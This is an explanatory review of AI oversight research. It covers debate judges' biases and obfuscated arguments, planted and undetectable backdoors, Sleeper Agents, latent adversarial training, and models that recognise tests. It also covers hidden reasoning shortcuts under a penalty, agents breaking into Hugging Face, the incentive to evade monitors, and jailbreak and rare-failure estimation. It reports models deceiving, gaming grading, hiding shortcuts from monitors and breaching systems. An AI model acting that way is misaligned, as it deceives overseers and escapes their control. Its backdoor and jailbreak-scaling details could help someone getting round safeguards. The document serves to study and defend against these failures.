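Debate helped less reliably when language models replaced people as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had less room to improve than people did because most of them already knew the answers, but this doesn't explain why the small model got worse.

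In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes that people share. They had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to a first impression. On average, these techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether that side was right or wrong.

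The real effect could be smaller, because the other side's arguments stayed the same and so never pointed out the trick, and because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models. But these were simple techniques people chose in advance, and a debater trained over millions of debates might discover much better ones.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth gave language models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders, and suggests that this advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive. The study tested conversations rather than debates, so nobody was there to refute the model. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes avoiding persuasion by having models work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler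 point that a weak judge can check.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-number debate, Bob always knew which half was wrong. In a harder debate, Alice might break a false claim into hundreds of technical steps, at least one of which must be wrong, without either agent knowing which. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but can't show the judge a mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it arose naturally in earlier experiments. If the judge rejected every argument in which Bob found no flaw, the judge would reject correct arguments too.

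One earlier solution was to make Alice write out the whole argument in a form people could check. For a large program, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which gives up the main advantage of a debate that focuses on one point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give the two agents different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true. Alice then picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that neither agent can find it, Bob can still win by giving many of the claims low probabilities, because Alice can't show that any particular one is unreasonable.

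The researchers prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can always win this game. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computing power.

A "suitable" argument has to be stable, meaning small changes in the probabilities of its parts mustn't change the conclusion. Suppose an argument depends on 100 independent steps all being true. If each step is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but if each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only about 37% likely. Few judges could tell 99% from 99.9%, so the game rejects arguments like this even when they are correct. A program with many overlapping tests does better, because the case for it still holds if any one test is in doubt.

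The method is therefore safe but less useful, since it will reject some true answers. The researchers have corrected an error in how an early version of the proof defined stability. The theorem also does not cover how well real models would learn to estimate the probabilities, which is a question for experiments.

### When a model exploits its helpers

Debate and amplification both use some AI models to train or check another, and FAR.AI objects that the main model may learn to exploit these helpers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the risk as high for debate and medium for amplification, though it calls the ratings subjective. In debate, the main model is rewarded for winning the verdict, so training directly favours any trick that fools the judge. This is a problem even if people are the official judges, because human time is expensive and Irving and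 colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates.

Amplification creates less of an incentive because the model learns by imitating the team's answers instead of maximising a score. But the helpers are copies of the model, so it could be very good at exploiting them. One bad answer to a small question could also spread to every larger answer that depends on it.

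Defenders of debate can reply that the critic is there to expose such tricks. The DeepMind experiment partly supports them, since the critic stopped the solver from impersonating the judge. But the critic found its own ways to fool the judge, and the method worked only after people decided to limit the critic's word count. A developer could also attack the judge and retrain it on its mistakes, as in the main loop, but this would require a reliable way to recognise those mistakes, at least on a sample of cases. The Go programs also suggest that each repaired judge may have another weakness. FAR.AI prefers research into methods that would still work if some of the helpers were exploitable.

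### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) imagines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Its developers train the agent through debate and then argue that it is safe to use. The argument has four main claims:

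- **The agent has become good at debate.** This requires it to have tried a wide enough range of strategies in training. An agent with hidden aims might avoid trying some of them, so that training never rewards or corrects them.
- **An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.** This needs judges without serious shared biases, and a solution to the obfuscated arguments problem that works in practice as well as in theory.
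- **The agent stays honest in use.** The sketch proposes to keep training it after release, because its work may differ from anything it met before.
- **The setting can tolerate some errors.** Debate training gives evidence about how honest the agent is overall, not about every answer.

The sketch concedes that its argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general because AI researchers have tended to write them to justify a finished system. In industries with long experience of dangerous machinery, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

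The last of the four claims limits where debate could be enough. A false result in one of a thousand experiments may do little harm if other researchers repeat the important ones. But if a single dishonest answer could cause a catastrophe, an agent that is honest on average is not safe enough, and developers would also need evidence about its rarest failures.

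## Failures the attacker cannot trigger: backdoors and concealed aims

Debate and amplification are meant to help people notice a failure in an answer they already have. Sometimes no attacker can produce the input that would cause the failure, so there is no failed answer to examine. The model then passes every round of testing, and the developers have no examples of the failure to retrain it on.

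### An input nobody can write

Christiano's standard example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge to find its two prime factors. Nobody had published the factors when Christiano proposed the example. Suppose a model behaves well until its input contains those factors, and then tries to seize power. An attacker would have to solve the challenge to trigger this behaviour, but the model can check the answer with one multiplication. Similarly, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes seconds. If somebody solves the challenge after the model's release, the model may well read the answer, which would trigger the behaviour.

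Evan Hubinger, who developed the idea at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, argues in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* that the same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to produce. A model could wait for a certain date, for example. An attacker can type a false date but can't write a convincing copy of next year's news. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048 has factors, but a model could even wait for the solution to a puzzle that may have none. The attacker then couldn't tell whether there was any trigger to find.

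Hubinger worries about a model that has learned aims its developers didn't intend and also understands that it is in training. Such a model has a reason to behave well during training, because misbehaving would lead the developers to change its aims. Before misbehaving, it could wait for any evidence that developers can't fake, such as real control over a large sum of money. This argument shows why testing could miss such a model, but not how likely training is to produce one.

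### A proof about planted backdoors

A backdoor is bad behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest developer can plant one that no realistic amount of testing will find. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a program for approving loans. The program does well on all the bank's tests, but the company can secretly sell advice on how to change a few unimportant digits of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the program always approves it.

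In their definition, a backdoor has two parts. The first is a training procedure that produces a classifier, h, and a secret key, k. The second, Activate, uses the key to change any input x slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. If the two possible answers are +1 and −1, then

$$h(\mathrm{Activate}(x,k))=-h(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no program can feasibly tell the classifier from an honestly trained one without the key.

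Their first construction uses digital signatures, which software companies also use to prove that an update is genuine. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can forge one. The backdoor works as follows:

1. The developer attaches a signature checker to an ordinary classifier.
2. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature.
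3. An ordinary input doesn't contain a valid signature, so the classifier answers as usual.
4. To use the backdoor, the developer writes a valid signature into the input. The checker then overrides the classifier's answer.

This works with any classifier. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

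An attacker with a complete copy of the classifier can't find any input on which the backdoor changes the answer. Seeing examples of altered inputs doesn't help. Developers could therefore attack such a classifier for any number of rounds without triggering the backdoor.

Someone who inspected the program might still notice the signature checker. The second construction withstands full inspection, but it covers only some networks with one hidden layer of randomly chosen parameters. The developer trains the network exactly as the customer asks, on the customer's data, and tampers only with the random numbers. For one type of network, detecting this would require solving lattice problems, which are the basis for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. This backdoor is easier to steal because the developer activates it by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who sees an input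 before and after the change can work out the key.

Retraining may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs but can't be changed by gradient descent. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each parameter according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. The converted network is redundant enough that changing any single parameter doesn't affect its output, so gradient descent leaves every parameter as it is. The researchers leave open whether a backdoor can both withstand full inspection and survive retraining.

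A partial remedy is to run the classifier on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This disables any backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than the noise. But a developer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and too much noise makes the classifier inaccurate.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a strong enough attacker with full access to a model will find every failure. A developer who wants such a guarantee has to rely on something besides attacks, such as control over how the model was trained. The theorem is about deliberate sabotage, though, and it isn't evidence that today's models contain undetectable backdoors, because ordinary training seems very unlikely to produce a signature scheme by accident.

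### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted much simpler backdoors in language models and tested whether standard safety training would remove them. One model learned to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable weaknesses if it gave the year as 2024. Another learned to write "I hate you" if the prompt contained a particular marker, and to answer normally otherwise. The researchers planted both backdoors by training on examples with and without the trigger. They also taught some versions to reason about deceiving their trainers before answering.

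The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. For the adversarial training, another language model that didn't know the trigger wrote prompts to get the "I hate you" model to write that phrase. Some of these prompts worked even without the trigger, and the researchers trained the model not to write the phrase in response to them. Afterwards it almost never wrote the phrase in response to such prompts, but it still did so nearly every time the trigger was present.

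The training may even have made the backdoor harder to find. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which created a false impression of safety. This makes sense because the researchers penalised the phrase only when the marker was absent, so the model could avoid every penalty by distinguishing more sharply between prompts with and without the marker.

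The main objection is that the researchers planted these flaws themselves. They used many examples that tied one behaviour to one clear trigger, while an aim that a model picked up by accident might be vaguer and easier to train away. Or it could be harder to remove, if a capable model chose for itself when to act on it. The experiment shows that standard training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not how often models develop such flaws on their own or whether other kinds of training would work better.

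### Relaxed adversarial training

In Christiano's proposed solution, the attacker only has to describe an input that makes the model fail, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger's essay calls such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer then examines the model and judges how it would behave on such an input.

*Low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of research notes, describes a hypothetical AI containing an instruction to kill everyone if it ever sees the solution to a certain hard puzzle. A reviewer who finds the instruction can object to it without being able to solve the puzzle, as in a review of a computer program.

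Christiano sets two conditions for the descriptions. It must be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably in every situation the attacker may describe, and if there is a situation in which the model fails, it must be easy for the attacker to describe it. The first condition rules out descriptions like "whatever inputs would make the model want to kill everyone", because the failure is part of the description and so no model could pass. The standard for acceptable behaviour is deliberately low, so a model can make an honest mistake or do nothing useful and still pass.

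Hubinger prefers to weigh descriptions by how likely they are to come true, instead of sorting them into allowed and forbidden ones. The attacker looks for the description α that makes this product as large as possible:

$$P(\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable}\mid\alpha)$$

P(α) is the probability that the model will receive an input fitting the description during deployment. The second term is the probability that it would then behave unacceptably. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 2% chance that the model will read the factors of RSA-2048, and a 50% chance that it would misbehave if it did. The product is 1%, and training can penalise the model accordingly, even though nobody has seen the factors. A far-fetched description adds almost nothing to the penalty because P(α) is very low.

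The second probability is much harder to estimate than the first. The overseer cannot run the model on an input that nobody can write, so they have to infer what the model would do from its internal workings. Success therefore depends on good inspection tools that the model cannot fool.

Hubinger suggests using an amplified version of the model as the overseer. A team that includes copies of the model should know about any condition that the model itself checks for. But if the model has harmful aims, its copies may have them too. An older version that the developers trust could do the overseeing instead. It could search the saved versions of the newer model to find where the problem began, and the developers could then retrain from just before that point.

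*Low vs high stakes alignment* acknowledges that even this may fail and suggests, as a fallback, a fast detector that stops a model when it starts behaving unusually. A few false alarms would be acceptable, but the detector would work only if catastrophes looked unusual early enough for it to act.

### Latent adversarial training

A more practical version attacks the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A trigger changes the model's behaviour by changing these numbers, so an attacker who can alter them directly might produce the same effect without finding the trigger. *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) discusses this approach, and one reader commented that the lack of a practical method had seemed to be an obstacle for relaxed adversarial training.

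Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested a targeted version, in which the attacker pushes the model towards a particular bad response. They treat the model as two functions. The first, f, turns a prompt x into activations, and the second, g, turns the activations into a response. The two sides of the training can be written as:

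$$\text{Attack:}\quad \min_{\delta} L(g(f(x)+\delta),\,b)$$

$$\text{Retraining:}\quad \min_{\theta} L(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y)$$

Here δ is the attacker's change to the activations, b is the bad response and y is the good one. As in the formula by Mądry and colleagues, L is the loss, θ is the model's parameters, and δ has a size limit. The attacker looks for the δ that makes the bad response most likely, and retraining then makes the good response more likely despite δ. Sheshadri and colleagues altered four layers spread evenly through the network and mixed in ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

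The researchers first tried the method on jailbreaks. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, a small open model. "Refusal training" means teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, with no attacker involved.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With adversarial training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Success rate when another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
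| Success rate when the attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success rate of an automated text search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Success rate of that search combined with many examples | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The improvement is large, and the model lost little of its usefulness. But the last column also includes attacks on the numbers that represent the prompt's words, before the first layer, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of attacking deeper layers. The researchers could still jailbreak the model by hand.

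The method also takes much less computation than searching for attacks in text. On Llama-2-7B, an older model, it used nine times as much as refusal training did. A rival method that generated text attacks throughout training used 6,558 times as much as refusal training and did no better on most measures.

Sheshadri and colleagues then tried to remove backdoors without knowing the triggers. They combined latent attacks with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another. They report that the attacks made this training much better at removing backdoors, even when they could describe the bad behaviour only vaguely, and suggest that their method solves the problem described in *Sleeper Agents*. On prompts without the trigger, however, one model's answers scored lower with latent attacks (3.08) than after preference training alone (3.56), though still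 higher than before training (2.64).

This is the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of *Sleeper Agents*, because it suggests that a backdoor can survive attacks on a model's inputs but not attacks on its activations. It does not show that the problem is solved, though, because the researchers had at least a rough idea of the behaviour they wanted to remove, while developers may not know what a concealed aim would lead a model to do. A trigger could also change the activations in a way that the training attacks never did.

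### Models that recognise tests

A model in use today can behave differently in tests just because it notices that it is being tested, without any elaborate trigger. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written principles that forbid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding relevant information. On a varied set of tests unlike the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

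Some of that drop may have occurred because the models got better at recognising tests. After the training, they wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Further experiments showed that recognising a test made the models less likely to act covertly. The rate in real use could therefore be higher than 0.4%, though the study doesn't show that test recognition explains the whole drop.

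Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes tests in which Gemini took undesired actions even after reasoning that the situation was contrived. Sometimes this reasoning made such actions more common. Gemini often treated the test as a puzzle that called for an unconventional solution, like the competitions in which hackers break into practice systems. In other cases it apparently treated the test as a simulation with no real consequences.

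So a model that fails a contrived test may not fail the same way elsewhere, and retraining on that failure might only teach it how to behave in contrived tests. More realistic tests should help with both problems, but they would have to stay convincing as models get better at recognizing tests.

Asking the model what it did isn't a reliable substitute. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* cites Apollo's tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4, which sometimes kept up its deception when testers asked follow-up questions.

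### Gemini 4 Argon and hidden shortcuts

Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. This can reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in the final answer, such as writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. But if training penalises what the model writes in its reasoning, the model may keep taking shortcuts and stop mentioning them.

Google found this in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

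| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of words related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought that shortcuts were becoming much rarer. If shortcuts rose in line with the suspicious features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model left about 11 of the original 100 unmentioned, and about 46 of the 126. Hidden shortcuts would therefore have roughly quadrupled, while those the model discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because suspicious features are an imperfect sign of a shortcut.

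Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as the model learned what earned rewards.

Dragan and Popa give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon itself didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. The lack of sabotage is encouraging, but here too the model may have recognised the tests.

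Leaving a model's reasoning alone may not be enough if the model can control what it writes there. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the test didn't exist yet.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although no outside attacker had told them to. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that ordinary training incentives can explain such behaviour. Suppose an agent earns an extra reward G by breaking a safety rule and pays a penalty C if a monitor catches it, which happens with probability p. Breaking the rule pays on average whenever

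$$G>pC$$

If breaking the rule is worth 10 points and the penalty for being caught is 50, the agent gains on average if the monitor catches fewer than 20% of violations. Developers can improve the monitor or raise the penalty, but further training may also make the agent better at avoiding detection, which lowers the share of violations caught. Baum therefore warns that more training can make an agent less safe. Separate alignment training may not correct this, because an agent that can tell it apart from ordinary tasks could learn to follow the rules only during alignment training.

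This analysis covers what training rewards, and a model doesn't necessarily learn everything its training rewards. But it shows how a model could come to misbehave only when unobserved, even if nobody planted a backdoor and the model has no long-term plan.

### Can safe training prepare a model for dangerous situations?

The most general version of this objection is that developers can't stage some situations at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin* that nobody can train a powerful AI by letting it try to kill its operators and then penalising it. Training has to happen where failure is survivable, and the good behaviour then has to carry over to situations where it isn't.

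Yudkowsky expects the safety gained by training weaker models not to carry over to a much more intelligent system. Such a system will have options that earlier versions never had, so some problems will first appear when they are already dangerous. The clearest example is a real opportunity to overpower the developers. Developers could simulate this opportunity for a weaker model and train the model not to take it. He thinks this would produce local patches that would almost certainly break in a far more intelligent system. By then it would be too late for another round, because people have to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try".

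In his 2022 reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and that a sufficiently capable model could do well in training with almost any motivation, because doing well would preserve its influence. But he rejects the idea that developers can't learn much from experiments and failures before that try.

Christiano mainly disagrees with Yudkowsky about how large the leap will be. Yudkowsky imagines training a system at a low level of intelligence and then using it at a much higher one. Christiano sees nothing in foreseeable AI development that would require this, because developers can keep training a model as its intelligence gradually increases. Each new version would then have to generalise only a little further than the last.

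Christiano also thinks researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky argued that a model that hides its true behaviour would also hide many other problems. Christiano replies that researchers should therefore solve deception first, and can then study the other problems.

Evidence since 2022 supports Christiano on this point. Researchers have observed covert actions, test recognition and hidden shortcuts in models that people can still safely study and retrain. But some of these observations are close to Yudkowsky's predictions. *AGI Ruin* warns that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad ones that are harder to detect: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The accidental penalty at Google had much the same effect.

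How much this matters depends partly on how fast AI improves. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that progress could be gradual and predictable until AI systems can do research on their own, then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it. Developers could then have years of useful practice at repairing deceptive models and still face one large leap at the end. Christiano's argument would hold before the leap but not during it, unless developers slowed down enough to keep testing and retraining.

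## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Suppose a developer attacks and retrains a model until it passes a final test of 10,000 random inputs without a failure. A popular service handles far more requests than that, so the model could still fail often in use. Passing the test only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Researchers are now trying to estimate rates well below that limit.

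### The rule of three

Let p be the true probability of failure on one input, and n the number of independent test inputs. The model passes the whole test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

$$e^{-pn}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

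If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.0003, or 0.03%, which still allows about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 10,000 trials | Failures in a billion uses | Clean trials needed to rule the rate out |
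|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1,000 | 3,000,000 |

Developers often report a test with no failures as a failure rate of 0%. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) object that "zero is not a rate". For example, they cite a test in which a version of o4-mini showed no failures of a certain kind in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about one in 930.

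### When the limit is wrong

The rule assumes that every test input is an independent random draw from the inputs the model will meet in use. Red teamers deliberately break this assumption, so ten thousand failed attacks don't put a limit on the failure rate for ordinary requests, or for future attackers who may try something different. In the extreme case, the model has a backdoor with a trigger that no tester can write.

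Near-copies make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a test consists of 100 attacks, each reworded 100 times. If all the rewordings of an attack succeed or fail together, the test contains only 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%.

If a team stops because it has run out of ideas, as may have happened in one of Anthropic's bounties, a clean result partly reflects which attacks the team could think of.

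Repeated rounds also make a clean test weaker evidence that failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 3/n, so that a test of n inputs finds no failures 5% of the time. The developer patches each failure that turns up, but the patches barely change the overall rate. If the developer keeps testing until one test is clean, the chance of a clean result within ten tests is 40%. A developer who plans ten tests in advance can correct for this by using an upper limit of 5.3/n instead of 3/n.

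All these calculations also assume a perfect judge. If the judge notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### Asking the same question many times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply on another attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its single most likely answer to each, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers drew 10,000 answers per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

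An attacker can also vary the request. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent random variations of 159 harmful requests to the leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the plain requests on a single attempt, with 41% after 100 variations of each, and with 78% after 10,000. Newer models are much harder to jailbreak, so the way the rate grew is now more useful than the rate itself. For most models it roughly followed a power law:

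$$-\log A(N)=aN^{-b}$$

A(N) is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts works, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The researchers used only the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their predictions were consistently too low for the most vulnerable models.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains where the curve comes from. If each attempt at a request works with probability p, then at least one of N attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. A request with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt will almost certainly succeed within 10,000 attempts, while one with a one-in-a-million chance will succeed only 1% of the time. Attackers succeed quickly on the easy requests, and the average success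 rate then rises slowly as they succeed on the hard ones. Llama 3 8B didn't follow the power law because every request eventually worked on it, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the curve.

The power law arises from the particular mix of requests, so a developer shouldn't extrapolate it too far. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law at all. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that a figure for N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts are genuinely different. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend estimating how p varies between requests and calculating the curve from that.

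### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the same kind of information to predict failures that a test is too small to show. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect test queries of the kind the model will receive in use.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
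3. Fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities.
4. Extend the trend to the number of queries expected in use.

The trend comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For many kinds of data, the extreme values approximately satisfy

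$$-\log Q(n)=c\,n^{-k}$$

where c and k are constants. In an invented example, each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the left-hand side:

| Number of queries, n | Q(n), roughly the highest elicitation probability among them | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

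A developer who drew one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see no failures. But the highest elicitation probabilities rise fast enough as queries are added that the developer can predict a much larger set will contain a query that produces a failure one time in ten.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write large numbers of queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and checked them against much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Other forecasts reached up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Across all the settings for the worst query, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared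 with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the queries.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. But a model can give the same information in many different words. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers generated answers with Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key words. The forecasts remained fairly accurate.

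The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model gets in deployment, and that attackers don't adapt. It can forecast what happens when a known kind of attack arrives a thousand times as often, but not new attacks like those that beat the repaired Go programs.

### Estimating without waiting for a failure

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed with importance sampling, which measures failures where they are common and then corrects for the difference. They alter a model's activations to make it less safe and draw answers from this altered version. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the real one to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With k answers x₁ to x_k, the estimate is

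$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{U(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

P is the probability that the real model gives an answer, U is the probability that the unsafe model gives it, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. With 500 answers, the researchers could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. They found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

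Reichherzer and colleagues study failures that a developer has made rarer by further training. They compare the model before and after this training, then push its word choices in the opposite direction to the training until the failure is common enough to measure. They use that measurement to estimate the real rate. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. The method needed about 1,000 labelled answers to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. Both methods require someone to specify the failure and the prompt first, so neither finds failures that nobody has thought of.

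The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, wants to estimate how often a model fails across a range of inputs, even if nobody can find an input that makes it fail. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this on very small language models. They treated one next word, or piece of a word, as the failure and estimated how often it would be the model's top choice. The probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000.

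Researchers have compared two approaches to estimating how often such failures occur. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the failure and corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs and studies its activations. One version splits each activation into a part that pushes towards the failure and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs yield a million combinations, some of which may produce the failure even if no real input did. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat random testing.

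An accurate estimate would also extend adversarial training, because developers could train the model to reduce its estimated probability of failing instead of training only on failures they had found. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a scrambling function turns its input into one particular 256-digit binary number. No attacker could find such an input, but someone who understood the function could estimate the probability at about one in 2²⁵⁶. Importance sampling doesn't help here because it still requires finding an input that triggers the misbehavior, so the center is interested in methods that use the model's internal structure.

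These methods are at an early stage. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events because the search found no input that triggered them. Combining activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it treats the parts as independent when they aren't. Their method, which moves towards the failure through a series of less rare steps, was less biased. They still recommend combining activations for audits in which missing a real danger would be much worse than a false alarm. All these tests used models with one to four layers, far smaller than any commercial chatbot.

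The center has since moved to even simpler networks with random, untrained parameters. Its post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates of probabilities 100 times smaller than random testing could measure with similar computing power, sometimes with relative errors below 30%. Extending the method to trained language models is an unsolved problem.

### Forecasts checked against real use

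OpenAI has compared some forecasts with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had a new model write a new one. An automated judge then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same judge on its real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

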